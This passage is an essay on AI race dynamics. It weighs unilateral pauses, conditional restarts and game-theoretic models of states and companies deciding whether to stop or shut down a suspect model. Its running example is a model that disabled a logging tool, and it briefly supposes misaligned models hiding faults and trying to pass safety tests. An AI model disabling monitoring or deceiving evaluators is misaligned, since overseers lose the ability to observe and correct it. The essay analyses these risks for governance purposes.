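The argument starts from how cooperation works in repeated games. Each side keeps its promises because if it cheated today, it would lose the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose cooperation is worth *w* a month to each side and the contest continues into another month with probability *q*. Future cooperation is then worth *wq*/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 90%, that equals nine months of cooperation, which is a good reason not to cheat. If *q* is 50%, it equals only one month. With AI, cheating might itself end the contest suddenly, because a state that reached some level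 of capability first could pull so far ahead that nobody could punish it afterwards.

A decisive AI training run is harder to detect than the use of a nuclear weapon. Everyone knows within minutes if a country uses a nuclear bomb, and its victims can retaliate. A training run happens inside a data centre, and until it reaches a decisive level of capability, it may look like ordinary commercial work, or even like the safety research that a pause is meant to allow, since both use the same chips.

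If a state can't estimate how likely its rival is to cheat, it might choose the option with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is the difference between the outcome it got and the best it could have got. If it pauses, the worst case is that its rival cheats and wins for good, whereas if it continues, the worst case is that it spoils a pause that would have held. On this argument the second loss is smaller, so the state continues. Its rival can work this out, so each side has grounds to suspect that the other has already started cheating.

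The weak point in the case for continuing is its assumption that the winner gets a prize. If the winner might lose control of its own system, continuing has a disastrous worst case too. Suppose a rival's permanent victory would be a loss of 80 units and a disaster with the state's own system a loss of 100. Under the rule of smallest regret, the state should then pause. If the two numbers were swapped, it should continue, so the recommendation depends on which outcome the person applying the rule already feared more.

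It may also be possible to detect cheating by watching hardware. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report by a working group under the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. The group assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that cheating would come to light reasonably soon. On that assumption, it concludes that a pause of at least ten years would be feasible. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips good only for running approved ones, while the old chips gradually went out of use. Stealing the new chips wouldn't help a cheat much, since they would be of little practical use for training a frontier model.

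Weinberg, who had doubted that a pause was possible, presents this as a serious answer, but it depends on a stable relationship between chips and capability. If researchers find much more efficient ways to train models, a modest hidden stock of old chips could reach the decisive level. The plan is also designed for pauses in development. Approved models would keep running, so a suspect one would stay in use unless somebody withdrew its approval.

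Secret cheating matters less to a developer considering shutting down one model. It isn't relying on anybody's promise and can assume, like the developer in the running example, that its rival will continue. But it loses the hope of a negotiated stop that would make the shutdown less of a disadvantage. The argument does lend some support to the worry about careful developers dropping out, because the people who would break a pause in secret are probably among the more reckless.

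### Saving the lead for the most dangerous stage

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read by people who worry about AI, makes a different argument for carrying on. In *Against SURA*, a post from the autumn of 2026, he attacks what he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of the position, which applies to companies, employees and countries that take the danger of misalignment seriously. Under SURA, the companies must stop even if they expect others to race on. Their employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a country such as the United States should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to continue. Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

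Alexander would prefer a global pause. He calls the effort to get one Plan A, but thinks it will probably fail. He calls everything else Plan C and, according to Mowshowitz, believes that a large share of the futures that turn out well come from it. Plan C works better if the leading companies employ many people who care about safety, and SURA would remove those people.

The clearest summary of what the companies would do under Plan C comes from a critic, Vitalik Buterin, who is best known as a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) breaks it into steps.

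1. The safety-minded companies race now and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

The plan makes sense only if a month's pause is worth more later than now, which is quite plausible. A company that stops just before the dangerous stage can study something very close to the dangerous model, with much better AI tools, while one that stops this year can study only this year's models, whose faults may not be those of the model that could cause a disaster. If the developer in the running example spends three months of its lead now on a fault that turns out to be trivial, it has one month left for later.

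The economics writer Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also opposes SURA and thinks a lead should be used up, but in smaller amounts. Safety measures take money and time, and he argues that a company can spare both only if it has a lead and some market power. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The measures he says a lead makes possible include more monitoring during training and "delaying whenever a risky situation comes up". A shutdown after a warning sign is a delay of that kind, so Decker's argument against a general pause is in part an argument for shutting down suspect models. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes it less urgent to keep the lead for the end. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

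If a company uses a month of its lead to investigate an odd result this year, it won't have that month later. A strict follower of Plan C should therefore be reluctant to shut down a model without strong evidence.

### The replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts more of Alexander's argument than his title suggests. He agrees that a global pause would be best and that people should also prepare for not getting one, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander overstates the conflict between the two plans, because a company that stops, or an employee who resigns and explains why, makes a global pause more likely. He thinks reasonable versions of SURA probably help Plan C too, though he isn't sure. He accepts that extreme versions could do harm and that Alexander would have a point if everyone who cared about safety left at once, but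 he says most people are deciding only for themselves.

Mowshowitz also says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks stopping is the obvious choice and puts the burden of proof on those who don't. The evidence threshold has no such rule, since it treats stopping and continuing as two options that each have downsides. A developer that accepted his rule would have to prove that its suspect model was safe enough to run, much as OpenAI's staff must show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Alexander thinks that SURA makes even a global pause less likely. Neither has much evidence about how public opinion would change if a large company stopped, because no leading company has stopped for good. Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), objects that Alexander argues against a weak version of the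 proposal, since a company could pause and then resume training if nobody followed.

Buterin objects that Plan C hardly differs from an ordinary race. He compares it with an openly domineering message from an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the reasoning is that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it faster than the bad guys. Buterin borrows a test from older essays in which Alexander himself praised methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence fails this test. Racing also fails, because it works equally well for anyone who has enough chips. A company in Beijing that thought of itself as the careful one could follow Plan C too, and then both sides would be racing. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in all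 this.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply. Alexander says he has always wanted a bargain, ideally among all governments and otherwise among the safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies may fail to reach one, but he doesn't think the better side should then give in. He thinks war is evil, but he still wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army.

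Pace offers two comparisons of his own. In the first, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to do so first, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that had dealt with the cartels would surely not reward the citizens. In the second, an AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device on the grounds that a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding.

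Ukraine's army, in Alexander's comparison, might lose but is unlikely to turn on Ukraine, whereas Pace's doomsday device endangers everyone, whoever owns it. The more likely a model is to be misaligned, the better Pace's comparison fits, so a warning sign should move a developer some way towards it. But the Mexican government in Pace's example can arrest both groups, while a developer deciding about its own model can only take itself out of the race.

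### What evidence would make them stop

Amodei's condition for stopping altogether is a loss of confidence that anyone can build AI safely. A fault in a single model could not establish that nobody can, because it might have an ordinary cause, and another method might fix even a fault that came back after retraining. Perhaps the evidence could only accumulate, as the same dangerous behaviour appeared in several generations of models that developers had trained in quite different ways. The leaders of a company in a race would also have strong reasons to believe that the next fix would work. Amodei's condition for holding back one model is far less demanding, since it requires only that something look wrong.

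For people who worry about national security, it matters a great deal whether they count the strategic cost of a shutdown when their own system turns out to be misaligned. At a strategic cost of 100 units, the threshold for shutting the system down is 51% if the cost applies only when the system was safe, but 102% if it applies in both cases. Because 102% is above certainty, even proof of misalignment could not then justify a shutdown. At a strategic cost of 20 units, this choice hardly affected the result.

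A supporter of Plan C could change course for several reasons. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only on some combination of assumptions, such as that alignment is very unlikely to succeed in a race, or that racing uses up valuable time. Warning signs could support the first assumption. If developers kept finding that they couldn't tell a corrected model from one that had learned to hide its fault, there would be little point in saving a few months for concentrated work at the end. A warning might also mean that the dangerous stage has come. A company that plans to stop at that stage therefore has to decide in advance how to recognize it. Otherwise, it can treat every warning as a reason to save its time for a worse one.

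### Whether anyone spends a saved lead

Until the second step of Plan C, a company that intends to pause later behaves exactly like one that doesn't. Outsiders have only the company's word that it will pause, which is much of the reason Buterin's complaint is persuasive.

The lead may also be very short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. An American company may be many months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company, and the time it can use depends on its lead over the nearest careless competitor. The safety-minded companies could have more time if they paused together, but only if all of them kept to the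 agreement, and Alexander concedes that they might not.

Even a real lead is hard to use fully, because no developer knows exactly how far behind its rivals are. If the developer in the running example thinks its competitor is four months behind but could be wrong by two months either way, it can safely plan on only two. Releasing the model "at the last possible moment" would require better knowledge of a rival's progress than companies are likely to have. A lead can also disappear before it is used, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario when hackers steal the model.

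Stopping later may not be much easier to justify than stopping early. As AI becomes more powerful, both the possible disaster and the cost of falling behind grow. If both grow tenfold in the running example, to 1,000 and 200 units, and the ordinary cost stays at 2, the threshold for stopping falls only from 18.3% to 16.8%. A company that kept going this year because its evidence was too weak would need nearly as much evidence to stop later, with its competitors closer and more money at stake.

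Amodei says that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points to stay true to its mission. By his account, it did this along the way, as Decker recommends, but Alexander wants companies to save their lead for a later stage, which none has yet reached.

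## The case for stopping first and resuming if rivals do not follow

Alexander's main objection to stopping unilaterally is that its supporters have no plan for what happens if everyone else carries on. Irving's plan is for the company to start again. He thinks Alexander pictured a company that stops unconditionally and fires its researchers. A company that is prepared to restart can decide beforehand how much of its lead to risk, and so limit the strategic damage.

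By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI's builders increasingly thought that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Tom Reed that an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough, but that the heads of the companies "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

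### Irving's proposal

Irving is proposing a development pause, so a suspect model would keep running unless the developer shut it down separately.

The company begins by announcing that it has stopped its capability research. In the narrow version, it stops only its frontier training runs, the large ones that produce its next leading model. In the wider version, it also stops small-scale research meant to make models more capable. The narrow version sets the company back less because researchers can keep finding better methods to use when training restarts, but for the same reason it is a less convincing sign of restraint.

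The company defines its own pause by naming the teams and projects it is stopping. This is easier than writing a shared definition, which would have to suit companies that organise their work differently. The company also invites other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition, so that it gradually becomes one they could adopt too. But because the company wrote the terms, rivals may suspect it of leaving out whatever it most wanted to keep doing.

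During the pause, staff who worked on capabilities move to products, which bring in money, or to alignment research. In the running example, the extra alignment staff could help find out why the model disabled the logging tool.

If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

Inviting others to join could raise legal problems. According to a Lawfare article, a company that chooses on its own to pause faces little risk under US antitrust law, because the relevant offence requires an agreement between companies. A formal agreement to pause is much riskier, since competitors would be promising to supply less. Irving's company is therefore legally safest while it acts alone, though according to both the article and Anthropic, a pause by one company would achieve little.

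### How a time limit caps the cost

Suppose that each month of lost lead costs the developer in the running example 5 units, so that its whole four-month lead is worth the 20 units used earlier. It pauses for at most *t* months. If the competitor follows at once, the developer loses no ground and gains 50 units from the reduced danger. If the competitor never follows, the developer loses 5*t* units and restarts. With *f* as the probability that the competitor follows, the pause is worth trying when

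50*f* > 5*t*(1 − *f*)

| Longest pause | Position if the competitor never follows | Most the pause can cost | Chance of being followed that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months ahead | 5 units | 9.1% |
| 2 months | 2 months ahead | 10 units | 16.7% |
| 4 months | level | 20 units | 28.6% |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 30 units | 37.5% |

A longer pause can be better than a shorter one. A competitor needs time to persuade its board and investors, so *f*, the chance that it follows, probably rises with the length of the pause. If a competitor has a 20% chance of following a two-month pause but only an 8% chance of following a one-month pause, the two-month pause gains 2 units on average and the one-month pause loses 0.6.

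The table also assumes that the company can restart at full speed on the day it chooses. If bringing the teams back together takes a month, a two-month pause delays its work by three months.

### The AI Futures Project's sequence

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States as a whole pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened. Even then, Lifland argues, the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

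Lifland wants research to stop as well as training. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run, with research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The pause is mostly a way to get a deal, since it couldn't last long enough on its own to make AI safe. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If David Sacks was right that the lead is six to nine months, the United States would have to restart within that time or risk falling behind.

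The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. The United States would deliberately give up much of its lead. That may be unavoidable if Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is right that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Ground lost during the pause would then matter little if the talks succeeded, but a great deal if they failed.

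No American competitor can gain from a national pause, which is an advantage over Irving's. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the government could impose one with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. They regard the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. One such rule would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training.

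They also expect a domestic slowdown to slow China. Chinese companies would have less advanced American methods to steal and less capable American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If so, each month of an American pause would shorten the American lead by less than a month.

### Losses that a time limit doesn't cover

Restarting won't recover everything a company loses during a pause. Researchers may leave for a rival, a danger raised in the older forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*. Readers of the post suggested that companies buy back their employees' shares, which would lose value if capability work stopped. Irving's plan keeps people in their jobs, but someone who trains large models may not want to spend months working on a product. If that person joins a more careless company, the pause has made that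 rival both more capable and more dangerous.

Customers would probably be more patient with a development pause than with a shutdown. During a pause, they keep the current model and have little reason to leave until a rival offers a better one. If the developer shuts down the model itself, customers lose it on the first day.

Opinions differ more about investors. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends in the short run on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart once it lost momentum, so a general pause probably means an AI winter, a long slump in the field. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so useful.

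Both could be right, since a two-year recovery would fit Grace's view and still ruin a plan that depended on restarting within months. A company that paused alone wouldn't end the investment boom, but investors could move their money to its competitor.

### Why a rival might wait

A competitor that wants to stop may still prefer that someone else stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. Until both have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that ruins both. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, but it earns less as the other pulls ahead. Once the danger is large enough compared with the profit from going on, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

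If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. If the news takes time to arrive, each firm would rather stop second, because the first to stop loses ground to its rival until the rival notices, and the second gives up little by waiting for proof. If the delay is long enough, both may race until the disaster happens.

The outcome also depends on whether each firm believes that the other would ever stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival would. If firms are slow to detect whether a rival has stopped, the two might still stop together. With faster detection, each firm loses less by waiting to check on the other, and beyond a certain speed neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is about four times faster than that.

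Stops in this model are permanent, and Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts for future work. The option to restart would help the firm that stops first, because it could resume competing with a rival that never stopped. But it could also encourage the rival to wait. If the first firm announces a two-month limit, the rival knows that it can gain two months by not stopping, and that joining may bring only a short period of safety unless the two firms agree on a longer stop.

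### Acting on ambiguous evidence about others

Irving disagrees with Alexander about how easy it is to get a company to accept a conditional pause. A conditional pause is less risky for the company than an outright one, so it might seem easier to accept. But it also requires the company to judge what its rivals are doing and how they will react, and then act on that judgement. Irving says companies tend not to act on this kind of evidence.

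Suppose the developer's two months are up. The competitor has postponed its next big training run without saying for how long, and it is still buying chips. Its chief executive said in an interview that the company would pause if a third company did. Sensible managers could disagree about whether this counts as following.

Irving's proposal also requires the company to judge what its rivals are doing, but only when it decides whether to resume. It can stop without that knowledge, and it stays stopped while the evidence is unclear. If it had instead promised to pause once others did, it would keep training while the evidence was unclear. The order matters if companies tend to leave things as they are when they're unsure. Still, staff and investors who want to restart will probably treat every unclear sign as proof that the competitor is racing.

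A fixed date removes most of the judgement about when to resume. The company could say that it will resume on 1 March unless a named competitor has publicly stopped its training runs by then. However, the competitor would also know the date and could wait for it to pass. An open-ended condition is harder to wait out, but somebody has to decide when it has failed.

Lifland's condition seems harder to apply than Irving's because it depends on a foreign government's intentions. China could keep talks going for a year without meaning to agree, and the pause's opponents in Washington could declare after a week that the talks had failed.

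*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, avoids some of this by requiring enough support before anyone stops. Researchers would sign a public pledge to stop work together if enough of their colleagues at other companies also signed. Signatures are much easier to verify than intentions, but this arrangement gives up the advantage of going first.

### Acting on ambiguous evidence about one's own system

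Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a developer whose model fails a set of evaluations pauses certain research and development, and other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. If the others ignored the scheme, a developer that kept to it could remain stopped indefinitely, with no limit on the strategic cost. Irving's rule limits that cost, but it allows a company to restart without fixing anything.

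Restarting a suspect model because a rival kept running its own makes little sense, since the rival's choice is no evidence that the developer's model is safe. A time limit on the shutdown helps only if the developer can learn or fix something before the limit expires.

A one-month shutdown has a strategic cost of 5 units. At that cost, a single alarm justifies stopping if the month's work removes the danger completely. If the work removes only half the danger on average, the threshold for stopping rises from 6.7% to 12.7%, and the developer needs more evidence before it stops.

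The difficulty Irving describes therefore also affects shutdowns. A developer that promises to shut down a model if it looks misaligned is promising to act on ambiguous evidence, and its managers have a financial stake in how that evidence is interpreted. The developer has some advantages over a company trying to judge a rival, since it can run more tests, search the training data for an innocent cause and compare the model with an older one. But a misaligned model may be trying to pass those tests.

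A rule based on dangerous capabilities is easier to apply. If a model breaks into a secure network during a test, the developer knows it has that ability. In the case of the model that disabled a logging tool, the developer knows what the model did but not why.

Lifland thinks that with current risk assessment, a government deciding whether to block a model probably can't avoid contested judgement calls. He would still rather give the government the power to block models than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. A government doesn't lose sales when a model goes offline, but it has its own reasons to keep the model running if the rival is another state.

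A developer could also set a fixed rule, like the fixed date for a pause. For example, it could shut down any model that disables monitoring twice and keep it off until engineers can reproduce the cause. That rule would already have shut down the model in the running example, possibly unnecessarily. With a competitor four months behind, managers would face pressure to make an exception the first time the rule applied.

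## The case that stopping pays even if the rival continues

Irving and Lifland both treat a pause as a sacrifice and try to limit it. Some writers doubt that it is much of a sacrifice, because winning the race is worth nothing if the winner can't control what it has built. Even a purely selfish state might then do better to stop. Nearly all the work on this idea concerns the race to *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything of economic value. In this section, stopping therefore means pausing development, although part of the reasoning also applies to shutting down one suspect system.

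### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

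A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on a rival's success falls from 1 to 0 as the *enmity* between them rises from none to full, so at full enmity losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

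| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. A team suffers from cutting its own safety only if it wins, so a team in a crowded race has less to lose by cutting it. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

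Knowing more about capabilities also adds to the danger, because teams cut safety when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, it can hinder the trust that teams need for an agreement.

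### Adding the cost of losing control

At full enmity, a team in that model is no worse off after a disaster than after a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction. Its players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the other gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *K*. A *K* of 4 means a loss four times as large as the gain from a safe win.

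Both states bear that loss because an uncontrolled system threatens its developer as much as anyone else. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts such a system with a missile or a nuclear warhead, which mainly harms the enemy. The builders of the atomic bomb also understood quite precisely how it worked, whereas a superintelligence could work as well as its builders hoped and still pursue its own aims.

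In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses can win without that risk. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)), where Δ is the capability gap and *σ* measures technological uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses moves faster, which is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability. If the two states are equally capable and *σ* is 0.1, racing raises that state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

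Let *r* be the probability that a state loses if both make the same choice. It does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*K* > *W*(1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*))*r*/0.15 − 1

and to pause against a racing rival when

*K* > 0.85*W*(exp(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*r*/0.15 − 1

With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, each of two evenly matched states switches from racing to pausing at a *K* of 1.59 if its rival pauses and 8.86 if its rival races. If one state leads by 0.2, it has an 88% chance of winning. This frontrunner pauses at any *K* if the laggard pauses, and at any *K* above 1.35 if the laggard races. Even if the frontrunner pauses, the laggard keeps racing until *K* reaches 3.56.

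### The four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible combinations into four "worlds". The table shows one point from each, with *W* and *σ* as before. Each pair of numbers lists the state's expected payoffs from pausing and racing, in that order.

| World | State | *K* | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Either of two level states | 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 | 0.06 or 0.28 |
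| Trust | Either of two level states | 4 | 0.50 or 0.20 | −0.31 or −0.18 |
| Safe Harmony | Either of two level states | 10 | 0.50 or −0.53 | −1.04 or −1.08 |
| Subversion | Frontrunner, 0.2 ahead | 2 | 0.88 or 0.53 | 0.51 or 0.45 |
| Subversion | Laggard, 0.2 behind | 2 | 0.12 or 0.21 | −0.26 or −0.20 |

In Preemption, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Trust, each does better by copying the other. In Safe Harmony, each does better by pausing, even if the other races.

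Subversion most resembles the running example. The frontrunner pauses because it still has a 62% chance of winning. The laggard races because racing raises its chance from 12% to 38%.

A state has less reason to race when luck counts for more, because it gains less by cutting corners. Doubling *σ* lowers the thresholds for level states from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers the thresholds, which are 0.81 and 5.9 when *W* is 0.7. That value of *W* probably fits two companies in the same country better than two hostile states.

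Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk themselves, with expert surveys in mind, but no survey they cite produced that figure. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction or permanent loss of control. In an older survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%, while median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5%. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain. Respondents were also judging AI in general, not how much riskier it is to race than to pause.

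### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

When *K* is 1, preemption is a prisoner's dilemma like the one described earlier. Both states would rather pause together (0.50 each) than race together (0.28 each), but neither can rely on the other's promise to pause.

In a *trust game*, also called a stag hunt, each side would rather pause than cheat if it were sure the other would pause, and races only because it isn't sure. At a *K* of 4, a state level with its rival should pause if it thinks there is more than a 31% chance that the rival will. At a *K* of 2, that chance must be more than 79%. The worse a loss of control would be, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will pause.

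Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust game if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and draw three conclusions from them.

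- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack before the project is finished. The project is too large to hide. If spies can get into it, the rival can keep up by stealing the results, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.
- A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the state that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress as well, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system.
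- The few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too. An American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Each danger is worse if the supposed advantage is larger, so this argument is strong against anyone who believes the advantage would be decisive. It is weaker against people who only want to keep a general technological lead over China, a position that Katzke and Futerman treat as separate and that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

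Their argument doesn't always favour stopping, either. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control it. A state that cares only about survival would then go ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

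*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, finds that the race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Let *A* be the value of getting there first, *B* the value of coming second, and *x* the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is greater than the harm from the added danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both can stay at the normal pace, provided each expects the other to. For example, if *x* is 0.2 and coming first is worth 10 units more than coming second, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the harm is less than 3 units.

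In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Superweapons and possible preemptive strikes make the dilemma worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

### A race that nobody wins

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, takes the argument furthest. Its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. On that view, a safe win is not among the possible outcomes.

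Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement answers no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* It argues that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that people normally solve such problems by trial and error, which a superintelligence wouldn't allow. The winner's character therefore makes no difference, because the AI wouldn't adopt the winner's preferences just because they built it.

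This contradicts Amodei's view that the danger depends on how carefully a developer works. If Amodei is right, it matters who wins, because a careful winner has a better chance of controlling its system than a careless one. MIRI's position is that care achieves almost nothing at today's level of understanding. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues can't settle this disagreement, because both are built on the assumption that a more careful winner is less likely to cause a disaster.

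If a rival's system is certain to kill everyone, a state loses nothing by stopping, but it doesn't save itself either unless the stop slows the rival or changes its mind. Barnett and Scher (2025) accept this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's governance team. Like Lifland, they suggest that the United States could halt first and then negotiate an international halt. But they doubt that a domestic halt would last, because other countries would eventually build dangerous systems.

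### Whether a lone stop reduces the danger

Safe Harmony seems to show that stopping can pay even against a rival that carries on. At a *K* of 10, though, a state level with its rival improves its payoff only from −1.08 to −1.04 by pausing alone. Even this small gain depends on the model's assumption that a pausing state can still win. The state has an 18% chance of finishing first, safely, which lowers the total risk of disaster from 15% to 12.3%.

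So a "pause" in the model means development with maximum precautions. If a state stopped completely, the rival would be certain to win, and the risk of disaster would stay at 15%. At a *K* of 10, the payoff would be −1.5 for stopping and −1.08 for racing. A higher *K* would lower both payoffs equally, so racing would still have the higher payoff. The frontrunner's good result in Subversion disappears in the same way.

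Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In all their games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because one accelerating country is enough to endanger both. Stopping alone therefore benefits a country only if it makes a disaster less likely, which it could do in at least two ways.

The first is that a losing system may also be dangerous. The models assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence, so only the winner's system matters. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, initially makes the same assumption and finds that stopping alone is worthwhile only if disaster is certain. In a reply to a reader, the writer adds that this changes if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Suppose two evenly matched states each build a system with an independent 15% chance of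 causing one. The total risk is 27.75%, but falls to 15% if one state stops. If losing is worth nothing and a safe win is worth 1, as before, stopping completely is worthwhile for that state once *K* is above about 2.8.

The second is that the state's own system may be more dangerous than its rival's, and a warning sign might show this. Suppose only the winner's system matters, the state's system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and the rival's has a 15% chance. Stopping completely then pays if *K* is above 1.43, however large the state's lead. If the state's system has a 30% chance instead, *K* must be above 4.67. If the two risks are equal, stopping does not pay at any value of *K*.

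This gives the developer in the running example a reason to find out why the logging tool was disabled. If the fault is specific to its own model, the developer has a selfish reason to shut that model down, even with the competitor four months behind. If the fault comes from training methods that both companies use, the competitor's model is probably just as dangerous, and the developer gains less by shutting down alone. It would then have a stronger reason to seek a joint stop and to tell its competitor what it had found. Either way, it would remain exposed to the competitor's system after shutting down its own.

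### How much evidence the argument needs

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a threshold for when a joint stop becomes stable. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game once the probability of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). For someone who thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

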